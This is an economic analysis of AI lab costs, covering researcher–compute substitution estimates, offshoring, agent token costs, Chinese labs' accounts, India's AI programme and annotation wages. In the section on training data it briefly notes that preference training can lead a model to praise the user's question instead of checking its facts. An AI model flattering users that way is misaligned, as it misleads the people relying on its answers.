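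Economists measure how easily a lab can substitute researchers for computing with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% cheaper relative to computing, a lab minimising its costs will raise the number of researchers per computer by σ%. If σ is 0, the lab needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. The two are called substitutes when σ is above 1, because each can largely take the other's place, and complements when σ is below 1, because a shortage of one makes adding more of the other less useful.

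For example, a lab might have 100 researchers and 100 computers, each costing $1 million a year. It then finds equally good researchers abroad for half the price. The table shows the cheapest way to do the same amount of research.

| σ | Researchers | Computers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | $150 million |
| 0.5 | 121 | 85 | $146 million |
| 1 | 141 | 71 | $141 million |
| 2 | 178 | 44 | $133 million |

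The original bill was $200 million. With fixed proportions, the lab saves only the $50 million given by the savings formula. At σ = 2, it saves $67 million because it gives up more than half of its computers.

#### What the estimates show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for four labs: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They wanted to know whether AI that could do research would rapidly improve itself or soon run short of computing. The effect of cheap foreign researchers depends on the same number. They modelled research effort with the standard formula used for the table:

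Research effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research computing, L is labour and γ sets the relative importance of computing. If labs minimise their costs, the formula implies that:

ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing)

σ is therefore the slope of a line. If labs respond strongly to the falling price of computing by buying much more of it per employee, the slope is steep and the two are substitutes. Using 27 yearly observations from between 2014 and 2024, Whitfill and Wu got σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

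The second version counts experiments instead of computation. As the best models grow, experiments must grow too for their results to hold for those models. If the leading model takes ten times as much computation to train, the same chips can run only a tenth as many experiments near that size. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the economic model, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is consistent with zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

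The two results differ because relative prices moved in opposite directions. Raw computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and labs spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if they were replacing researchers with computing. But the cost of experiments near the size of the best models rose even faster than researchers' wages. Labs still spent a growing share on those experiments, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

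One reason to prefer the second version is that σ fell from 2.58 to about zero when the size of the leading models was added to the equation. Whitfill and Wu point out that σ should have stayed roughly the same if raw computing were the right measure. But the second version relies more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu assume that every lab's research computing was always a third of its training computing, a ratio taken from one report about OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. The headcounts also do not separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

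Later work has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1, and works out when AI could replace human researchers. It does not estimate the elasticity or model all the ways research uses computing. Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli used to analyse Anthropic's acceleration, assumes an elasticity of exactly 1.

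#### What each value would mean for Anthropic

The difference matters a lot to a lab with a small staff share. Suppose that staff account for 10% of the cost of a lab like Anthropic and computing for 90%, and that the lab can hire equally good people anywhere at a quarter of the price. It saves 7.5% of its total cost at σ = 0, 13% at σ = 1, and 31% at σ = 2.58, which is about three times its staff share.

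To save that much, the lab would have to cut its computing by more than 60% and employ about 14 times as many people. Anthropic would need about 73,000 employees, all as good as its present staff and willing to accept a quarter of the pay. Meta has about 67,000 across all its businesses. No lab in Whitfill and Wu's data tried anything similar, so their higher estimate is weak evidence that it would work. A small shift from computing to researchers is more plausible but would add much less to the saving.

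### Scarcity, coordination, security and export rules

Skilled people are scarce partly because they learn by doing the work, and it is hard to gain experience of training models on a large cluster without access to one. A lab that wants cheap frontier researchers may therefore have to train them itself, after which other labs can offer them international salaries. The wage ratio rises towards one as the staff become more useful.

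Distance also slows a team down, and delay is expensive when computing dominates the bill. Moving half of Anthropic's staff cost offshore would save 3.6%, but the saving would disappear if the project took 3.8% longer at the same yearly rate of spending, a delay of two weeks per year of work. A team split between San Francisco and Bengaluru, whose clocks differ by more than twelve hours, could easily lose that much time waiting for answers. Moving half of Goertzel's staff cost on the same terms would save 32%, and his project would have to take 47% longer before the saving disappeared.

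Working in shifts can recover some of the time. A team in India can watch a training run while Californians sleep and fix a fault before it wastes a night of computing. This helps most with work that people can hand over with clear instructions, such as maintenance and testing, and less with research in which people need to discuss one experiment before planning the next.

Security limits which jobs can move offshore. A trained model is a file of numbers that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, but anyone who copies the file gets the model for almost nothing. An employee may also be able to carry the most valuable methods in their head. Every additional office exposes these secrets to more people and machines, unless the lab restricts what staff there can see. Those restrictions make the staff less productive, which raises the effective wage ratio.

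Export rules also limit what work a lab can move abroad. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so an American lab could not simply build a frontier cluster beside a team in Beijing or Shenzhen. American law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. Much ordinary programming falls outside these rules, so a lab can move work on its website or billing software abroad more easily than its research on chips and model training, where its most expensive people work.

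### AI agents as a rival to offshore staff

AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding and fixing a software fault. They can do much of the work that companies would otherwise send to countries with lower wages. An employer that uses them replaces some of its spending on wages with spending on computing.

PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, calculates the price of their work as follows:

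Cost per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × average number of attempts

Its typical task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per attempt. In June, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) listed Claude Mythos at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus. Each attempt therefore costs $3.00 with Mythos and 60 cents with Opus. If half of attempts succeed, a completed task costs an average of $6.00 with Mythos and $1.20 with Opus. An Ethiopian freelancer at $25 an hour would have to finish the task in about 14 minutes to match the cost of Mythos, and in about three minutes to match that of Opus.

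This calculation is too favourable to the agents because it treats every attempt as independent. As PitchBook notes, a model that misunderstands a task will often misunderstand it again. In the extreme case, an agent completes half of the tasks at the first attempt and fails the others however often it retries. Somebody also has to check the work. Fifteen minutes of the freelancer's time costs $6.25, which is more than the tokens cost, and fifteen minutes of an average Anthropic employee's time costs about $160. Lower-paid staff who can check work well could therefore remain useful even if agents did most of the programming.

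Heavy use can also cost much more than the price of one task suggests. Uber used up a year's AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to Buntz. That cap comes to $18,000 a year, nearly half of the $39,000 that Goertzel's cheapest version allowed for an employee.

Agents reduce the advantage of low wages even when staff abroad use them too, because tokens cost the same everywhere. If an American programmer costs $130,000 a year and a foreign one $32,500, the foreign programmer costs 25% as much. Adding $18,000 a year of AI use for each raises that to 34%.

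The savings formula also works for AI agents if their cost replaces the foreign wage. If agents took over half of Anthropic's staff work at a tenth of the cost, the company would save 4.4% of its expenses. Moving half of the remaining staff cost abroad at quarter pay would then save another 1.8%, compared with 3.6% without agents. Agents and offshore staff would do the same jobs, so each saves less as the other takes over more of the work.

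#### Has Anthropic needed fewer people?

Anthropic is a good place to look for this effect, because its own model wrote more than 80% of the code it added in May 2026. So far, agents have made its staff more productive without reducing the number it wants to employ. Its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, though the company said this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It employed five times as many people in September 2026 as at the end of 2024, and in August it had more than 500 open positions.

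Bottlenecks may explain part of this. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, and his readers discussed what happens when coding gets faster but the rest of a researcher's job doesn't. If a researcher spends half the week coding and half on work that code can't replace, free and instant coding would at most double the number of projects, because the researcher could then spend the whole week on the other work. An eightfold rise in code is well above this limit, so either code can replace some of the other work or much of the extra code adds little. The same limit applies to hiring cheap programmers abroad, because researchers would still have to do the half of the job that isn't coding.

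Evidence on how much AI speeds up research as a whole has improved during 2026. In May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of answering such surveys accurately. For its November assessment, METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

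AI could save a lab more than moving staff abroad would, whether AI's share of the acceleration is METR's 80% or below 50%, as Tadepalli argued. If a lab's progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for half of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.5 times as fast as before. At the same yearly spending, AI then reduces the cost of a given amount of progress by 25%, or by 40% at METR's figure. Even if AI accounts for only a tenth of the increase, the reduction is 5%, more than Anthropic would save by moving half of its staff cost to a country where pay is a quarter as high.

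## What labs in China and India show about building with cheaper staff

Chinese AI labs pay much less than American ones, and the best Chinese models are only a few months behind. Two of these labs, MiniMax in Shanghai and Z.ai in Beijing, had to publish their accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which lets us test whether cheap staff make advanced AI cheap. Low pay saves MiniMax a lot relative to its own small budget, but it explains only about 2% of the difference between MiniMax's spending and Anthropic's.

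### The accounts

Epoch AI took its breakdown of the two companies' costs from their listing prospectuses. The table also includes later results, and the 2026 figures are unaudited.

| Lab | Period | Operating costs | Research computing | Staff | Staff share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $314 million | $142 million | $48 million | 15% |
| MiniMax | First half of 2026 | $450 million | Not separated | $69 million | 15% |
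| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $312 million | $183 million | $72 million | 23% |
| Z.ai | All of 2025 | $626 million | Not separated | $190 million | 30% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2026 | $464 million | Not separated | $72 million | 15% |

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives operating costs of $400 million for the full year, including $253 million for research and development. These figures exclude changes in the value of preferred shares, which added $1.6 billion to the reported loss but involved no spending.

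The $142 million for research computing is well supported. MiniMax reported in its prospectus that cloud services for training cost 266.5% of its revenue, which gives the same amount. It also counts fine-tuning and experiments as research. The company owns no training clusters, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO prospectus treasure-hunting!* (Zhipu is Z.ai's older name). Its research spending is therefore mostly rent, with no large chip purchases elsewhere in the accounts.

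Z.ai's staff share rose to 30% in 2025 because the company gave employees a large amount of stock before the listing. Without those awards, it would have been about 20%. In the first half of 2026, the awards shrank and computing costs grew. Research spending in that half was a third higher than in the previous six months, although the number of employees fell from 1,094 in December to 981 in June.

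Staff made up 19% of Anthropic's expenses in the first half of 2026, slightly more than at either of the Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. The shares are similar because the Chinese labs spend less on computing as well as on pay. In 2025 MiniMax spent about $620,000 a year on computing per employee. Anthropic's figure in the third quarter of 2026 was $7.4 million, twelve times as much.

### What an employee costs

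MiniMax had 385 employees at the end of September 2025. Dividing the $48 million staff bill by that number gives $125,000 per employee for nine months, or $166,000 a year. But the company was growing, so it had fewer people for most of the period. If the average headcount was 350, for example, each employee cost $183,000 a year.

The staff bill is also uncertain. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports staff costs of $35.9 million for the first half of 2025. That would leave only $12 million of the nine-month total for the third quarter, so the half-year and nine-month totals may not cover the same items. At the first-half rate, staff costs for the nine months would have been $54 million, and the staff share would have been 17%.

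By June 2026 MiniMax had 568 employees, and its staff bill for the half-year was $68.9 million. That is $243,000 per employee per year, or $143,000 without share awards. Z.ai's staff cost about $146,000 each per year. Z.ai's headcount was falling, so using the average headcount gives a lower figure of about $138,000.

Anthropic's average employee costs $1.28 million a year, or $475,000 without shares. MiniMax's wage ratio is therefore about 0.19 with shares and 0.30 without. These ratios compare whole companies, not people doing the same job. ChinaTalk notes that the average age of MiniMax's research team is under 30, so some of the difference probably reflects experience rather than location.

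If MiniMax had paid its 568 employees at Anthropic's rate, its costs for the first half of 2026 would have been $745 million instead of $450 million, so lower pay saved it 40%. Excluding share awards, which are worth a lot at Anthropic because investors value the company highly, the saving is 18%.

Either saving is substantial for a company of MiniMax's size, but Anthropic spent about $17 billion in the same six months. Even with American salaries, MiniMax would have spent less than a twentieth of that, so most of the difference must come from something other than pay.

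### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the usual example of cheap Chinese AI. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, excluding wages.

DeepSeek counted 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. The main training took 2.664 million, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It says the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

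The chip-hours are believable. Training a model like V3 takes about six operations per token for each active parameter. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and the active ones are those V3 uses for a given token.) With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in 2.664 million chip-hours, the chips would have to run at 35% of their peak speed, which is ordinary.

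DeepSeek later turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. In *Nature* in September 2025, it put the cost of that step at $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours at the same price. Including V3, the total was about $5.9 million, still excluding research and staff.

If V3's final run made up the same share of research computing as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the whole research programme would have needed $25 million to $58 million of computing. V3's technical report lists nearly 200 contributors. At MiniMax's 2026 rate of $243,000 each, a year's pay for that many people would be about $49 million, almost nine times the cost of the final run.

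Outside estimates of DeepSeek's hardware are much higher. In *DeepSeek Debates*, the research firm SemiAnalysis (2025) estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, which cost $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million to operate, or about $640 million a year over four years. This estimate is uncertain because SemiAnalysis could not inspect the machines, and some of them may have served customers or the hedge fund. It is consistent with the $5.6 million figure, which covers only V3's final run on 2,048 chips for about two months.

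The $5.6 million figure was less unusual than it seemed, even as the price of one run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold a year, so he considered V3 close to the trend. Amodei had a commercial interest in playing down a rival, but V3's published size supports his view.

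### Moonshot and the models of 2026

In November 2025, CNBC reported that Moonshot, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models, had spent $4.6 million training Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, replied that this was not an official number and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up so much of it.

The next table shows the estimated cost of the main training run for each of four Chinese models, based on the model's size and training data. The estimates assume H800 chips at $2 an hour and 35% utilisation, regardless of the hardware each lab used.

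| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Price of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | $5.3 million |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | $4.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 32 trillion | $15 million |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | August 2026 | 18 billion | 30 trillion | $5.2 million |

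The method gives almost the same price for V3 as DeepSeek did, and its price for K2 is close to CNBC's figure for the model built on K2. The method leaves out reinforcement learning, which became a larger part of training in 2026, so the later models probably cost more than the table shows.

The largest models are also growing. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TMTPost's *MiniMax 的中报魔术*, a Chinese analysis of MiniMax's half-year results. If K3 uses the same fraction of its parameters for each token as K2 and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its main training run would have cost about $26 million.

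Even that is small compared with the labs' total spending. GLM-5.3-Flash's main run would have cost about $5 million, but Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports research and development spending of $317 million for the half-year, about sixty times as much. Moonshot told its staff at the end of 2025 that it had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash, enough for 300 training runs at CNBC's price. A lab that expected to spend only a few million dollars per model would not need that much.

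### Why the totals are low

The largest measurable reason Chinese labs spend less is that they use less computing. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, 23 times what MiniMax spent on everything except staff. Training Grok 4 took about 150 times as many operations as training V3. Since both labs' chips had the same peak speed and similar rental prices, nearly all the difference in training cost comes from the number of operations.

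The labs had to show some of this restraint because American export controls limit the chips they can buy and because they had less money than their American rivals. So a lab with a smaller computing bill did not necessarily find a cheaper way to do the same work.

Efficient methods did help, though. V3 uses a design called a mixture of experts, in which only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are used for each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at low precision, which is faster. Z.ai found another saving in 2026 by training GLM-5.2 for an extra month instead of building a new model. The result, GLM-5.3, completed over 50% more of the coding tasks in the company's own test. American labs use many of the same techniques, so the Chinese labs' advantage is probably much smaller than these examples suggest.

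Labs also save money by using published research. GLM-5.3-Flash uses a way of connecting a network's layers that DeepSeek had described a few months earlier, and Z.ai used SGLang, a free program with academic origins, as the base for the software that runs the model. Z.ai did not have to pay for the experiments behind either. The accounts can't show how much it saved, because they record only what a company bought.

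Distillation is even harder to value. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together extracted more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 5,000 output tokens, priced at Claude Opus's $25 per million, the whole set would have cost about $2 million. The labs might have had to spend far more to produce examples of the same quality, or might have managed nearly as well without them.

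DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it collected contained some text written by OpenAI's models. The evidence of distillation is stronger for MiniMax, which accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Yet its main language model of 2026 was weaker than Moonshot's and Z.ai's, so access to Claude's answers was not enough to catch up.

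Cheap electricity can explain very little of any saving. Chinese local governments have offered to halve the power bills of data centres that use domestic chips, but energy was only 2–6% of the cost of the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, so halving it would cut the total by 1–3%.

Direct government grants also look small. Z.ai recorded other income of 41 million yuan in the first half of 2026, most of it interest, against operating costs of 3.1 billion yuan. Even if all of that income had been grants, it would have covered about 1.3% of the costs. That figure excludes state funds' purchases of shares in the company and subsidies that lowered the price of renting computers. ChinaTalk describes Z.ai as a favourite of state investors, while MiniMax relied more on private ones, including Alibaba and Tencent. These investments helped the companies pay their costs without reducing them.

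Domestic chips have not clearly saved money either. Z.ai serves its models on more than 100,000 of them, and its cost per token fell by 80% in the first eight months of 2026. But the company had to write special software to work around the chips' limited memory, and even then it judged them only comparable in value to imported chips for coding.

### How far behind, and what catching up costs

The best Chinese models with downloadable weights, led by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, were about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December 2026. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* from benchmark scores collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

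The gap depends on the task. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Z.ai's model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at CyberGym, which tests finding software flaws, but lost to both at ExploitGym, which tests exploiting them. The leading American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the labs' best models is probably wider than the gap between their released ones.

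Chinese labs' models also differ widely in performance. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index and Kimi K3 scored 57, but MiniMax's M3 scored only 45, according to Z.ai and TMTPost. MiniMax and Z.ai both had access to cheap staff, and each had spent about $300 million on research in the previous half-year. MiniMax spread its money over video, speech and music as well as text, which may explain part of the difference.

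A lab that follows the leading labs can save money by waiting. Better algorithms and chips cut the cost of training a model of fixed quality about 4.5-fold a year, so waiting three months saves 31% and waiting six months saves 53%. The lab gets the full saving only if it learns about the better algorithms or discovers them itself.

Waiting three months therefore can't explain why MiniMax's costs are so much lower than Anthropic's. A follower must save in other ways, perhaps most importantly by knowing what is possible. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, other labs learned that large-scale reinforcement learning could produce such a model, even though OpenAI kept the method secret. They could then focus their experiments on an approach they knew could work.

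Keeping up with rival labs is still getting more expensive. Citi forecasts that MiniMax will have an adjusted loss of $710 million in 2026, almost three times its 2025 loss, according to TMTPost. MiniMax has raised the limit on its Alibaba Cloud purchases from $375 million to $1.2 billion over three years. It plans a model with about 3 trillion parameters to compete with Kimi K3.

In July 2026 MiniMax raised about $2 billion from new shares and convertible bonds, and promised around 80% of it to AI infrastructure. Z.ai raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) in the same month, according to 李 (2026) in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. At the rate each company was spending in early 2026, the money would last MiniMax more than two years and Z.ai more than four, which suggests that both expect their costs to rise.

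### India: low wages without a frontier lab

India is a better test of what low wages alone can achieve, because it has millions of programmers and no lab close to the frontier. At an event in Delhi in June 2023, the investor Rajan Anandan asked Sam Altman whether a team of three strong Indian engineers with $10 million could build something substantial. Altman said it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but that it was their job to try anyway.

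At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million would pay for 5 million hours. That is less than two runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, with nothing left for staff or experiments, so Altman was right that $10 million would not pay for a competing lab. But eighteen months after he said so, a good model's final training run did cost less than that, and a team that could copy proven methods would need fewer experiments.

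Altman's tone had changed by February 2025, when he returned to Delhi about two weeks after the release of R1. He said that people had taken his earlier remark out of context. He said training the most advanced models was still expensive, but smaller models and reasoning models had created new opportunities, and India should be one of the leaders in AI. OpenAI had commercial reasons to be encouraging, since India had become its second-largest market, but he was right that these models had created new opportunities.

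Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, had raised about $54 million by the end of 2025, some of it from Anandan's firm, Peak XV. It adapted one of its early models from a model made by the French company Mistral. In April 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam to build a national language model from scratch and allocated it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months.

In February 2026 Sarvam launched a model with 105 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active, trained on about 12 trillion tokens. By the method used above, its main training run would have cost about $1.2 million. Sarvam reported that the model beat the original R1, then a year old, on several tests. Training it took between a fifth and a quarter of the computation used for V3, the model on which R1 was built. A threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would account for most of that reduction, so the result is about what a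 competent follower should achieve, though the model is still far from the frontier.

Sarvam had enough chips for a final run. Used continuously for six months, its allocation would have provided about 18 million chip-hours, more than six times what V3's run took. But DeepSeek had years of experiments behind it, and High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced chips before the American export controls began. A lab starting from scratch needs time as well as money to gain that experience.

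The allocation came from the IndiaAI Mission, a programme the government approved in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. About 44% of the money was for computing. By late 2025 the programme had selected twelve teams to build models and made more than 38,000 chips available at a subsidised price of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Spending started slowly, and the government cut its estimate for the year to March 2026 from 2,000 crore rupees to 800 crore, or about $90 million.

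MiniMax's accounts show why cheap engineers could not make up for a budget as small as the IndiaAI Mission's. Even with no staff costs, MiniMax would have spent $381 million in the first half of 2026, or about $760 million a year. That is three times the Mission's average annual budget, which has to support a dozen teams as well as training programmes and start-ups.

Private investors in India did not fill the gap. China's labs could turn to Alibaba, Tencent and High-Flyer, which had made large profits from technology or trading and were willing to risk some of them on AI. India's largest technology companies earn their money by selling programmers' time to foreign clients, which requires little research. India spends about 0.6% of its national income on research and development, compared with about 2.7% in China.

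The researchers most likely to start a frontier lab could earn far more abroad, so low wages at home gave them a reason to leave. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, two of the eight inventors of the transformer, took their first degrees in India and did that work at Google in California.

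## Buying training data where wages are low

People in India, Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela have long prepared training data for other countries' models, though India's low wages did not produce a frontier lab there. Data annotation is the easiest labour in an AI budget to buy abroad, and some annotators earn only a dollar or two an hour. The leading labs now also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers American rates for their time. Even so, paid human data appears to make up only a few per cent of the labs' costs.

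### What people are paid to do

A language model first learns by predicting text, most of which its developer has copied from the internet. People then supply what that text lacks. The simplest job is labelling, such as marking the pedestrians in a photograph or flagging a violent passage. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that workers must sort and annotate thousands of examples to teach a system to write autopsy reports. Other workers write answers for a chatbot to imitate, or choose the better of two answers it has written, so that the developer can train it to produce answers people would prefer.

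*Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature on the industry, points out that preferences are a crude signal. A model can learn to praise the user's question instead of checking its facts. Labs have therefore turned to rubrics, detailed checklists of what a good answer must contain. In October 2026 the Chinese news site ifeng carried an account of a project in which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took hours, and reviewers then checked the result. Software needs less of this work because a computer can test whether a program runs, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement.

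To train agents, developers also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are working copies of a website or office program with tasks to complete and a way to score the outcome. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost $6 million, and a lab can reuse them for later models.

### Costing a batch of work

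The price of a batch depends mainly on how long each item takes and what the worker earns:

Price to the lab = (items × minutes per item ÷ 60 × hourly pay + checking) ÷ (1 − contractor's margin)

The contractor recruits and manages the workers, and its margin is the fraction of the lab's payment that it keeps. Suppose a lab wants people to grade 10,000 chatbot answers, at 15 minutes each. Checking adds a fifth to the labour cost, and the contractor's margin is a third.

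| Step | Kenyan annotator at $2 an hour | American doctor at $180 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 hours of grading | $5,000 | $450,000 |
| Checking | $1,000 | $90,000 |
| Contractor's margin | $3,000 | $270,000 |
| Price to the lab | $9,000 | $810,000 |

Hiring a doctor to grade the answers costs $810,000, 90 times the $9,000 for the cheaper grader. The lab wastes the extra $801,000 if the grader only has to judge whether an answer is rude. For judging whether a dose of medicine is safe, though, cheaper grades may be worthless unless they come from a doctor in a country with lower wages, such as Kenya.

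The Kenyan price is also too low, because a contractor there may keep much more than a third.

### What the lab pays and what the worker gets

The best-documented case involves OpenAI and Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi. *TIME* magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour to label descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of that rate. Sama replied that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also paid for offices, benefits, team leaders and quality checks.

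At $12.50 an hour including checking, the batch in the table would cost $31,250 instead of $9,000. The American doctor would then cost 26 times as much, rather than 90 times. A lab that looks only at wages will overestimate the savings from moving the work.

Paying the annotators more would have cost OpenAI little in this case. Its contracts were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at $12.50. An extra $2 an hour would have doubled the pay of the best-paid annotators and added $32,000, or 16%, to the bill.

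Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that data workers in Kenya still often earn just a few dollars a day. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography and then worked a second job impersonating a sex chatbot. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health care and looser confidentiality agreements.

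In 2023 more than 180 people who had moderated Facebook posts in Kenya also sued Meta and Sama over their dismissal and working conditions. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Meta could face trial there. Meta has said that it requires its contractors to provide counselling and to pay above the local industry standard. The case concerns moderation rather than AI training, but Sama hired for both in the same city, and both can involve hours of disturbing material.

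In the Philippines, workers complained mainly about pay that arrived late or not at all. In 2023, *The Washington Post* interviewed 36 people who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. All but two had seen a payment delayed, reduced or cancelled after they finished a task. Scale replied that such problems were "exceedingly rare" and that it was improving the system. The workers had no contract that guaranteed a minimum wage, so a slow week or a rejected task could reduce their income.

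Venezuela became a source of annotators when its economy collapsed and educated people needed foreign currency. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022 that Venezuelans on Scale's Remotasks platform averaged little more than 90 cents an hour. Scale has said it aims to pay at least a local living wage.

Karya, a non-profit in Bengaluru, India, sells speech recordings and other data to technology companies at market prices, but pays workers about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. This suggests that other contractors could pay more without raising their prices. However, Karya is small and has had help from donors, so its costs may not be typical.

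These investigations focused on places where reporters had heard complaints. A broader survey by the International Labour Organization, published in 2018, covered 3,500 people in 75 countries who did small online tasks, including annotation. They averaged $4.43 per paid hour, but only $3.29 when they included the time they spent looking for tasks and taking unpaid tests. The formula above needs the rate per paid hour, which overstates what workers earn for all the time they put in.

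The supply of low-paid workers has continued to spread. Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) describes highly educated young people in Cameroon who annotate data for foreign platforms for very little money and no employment rights. One student works evenings at an internet café, where an old generator keeps him online during power cuts.

### Doctors and lawyers by the hour

Models can now do much of the work that once went to annotators without special training, and the models' mistakes have become harder to find. A grader without legal training, for example, may not be able to tell whether a model's legal argument is sound. Labs have therefore begun to hire people with professional experience, usually through a contractor.

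Surge AI, one of the largest data-labelling companies, built its business on better-paid annotators, who earned around $30 an hour. It took in more than $1 billion in 2024, according to *Feeding the machine*, compared with $870 million at Scale. Workers in California are suing both companies for unpaid wages, claiming that they were really employees.

Mercor began in 2023 by matching foreign engineers with technology companies, then switched to supplying experts to AI developers, who kept asking for them. In 2025 it paid specialists up to $200 an hour and all its contractors together more than $1.5 million a day, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 people more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per person per day, which would be about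 three hours' work at $45 an hour.

Advertised rates have risen too. In October 2026 recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for physicists who study solids and liquids, and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which compiles job advertisements, shows a much wider range in early December.

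| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Differences in where platforms recruit explain only part of the pay gap. In law, medicine and finance taken together, Surge advertised a median of $300 an hour. That was 12.5 times the lowest median for jobs open to Americans, $24, and 25 times the lowest median anywhere, $12. The rest of the gap probably reflects seniority and the difficulty of the task, although the advertisements don't show how many people the platforms hired at each rate.

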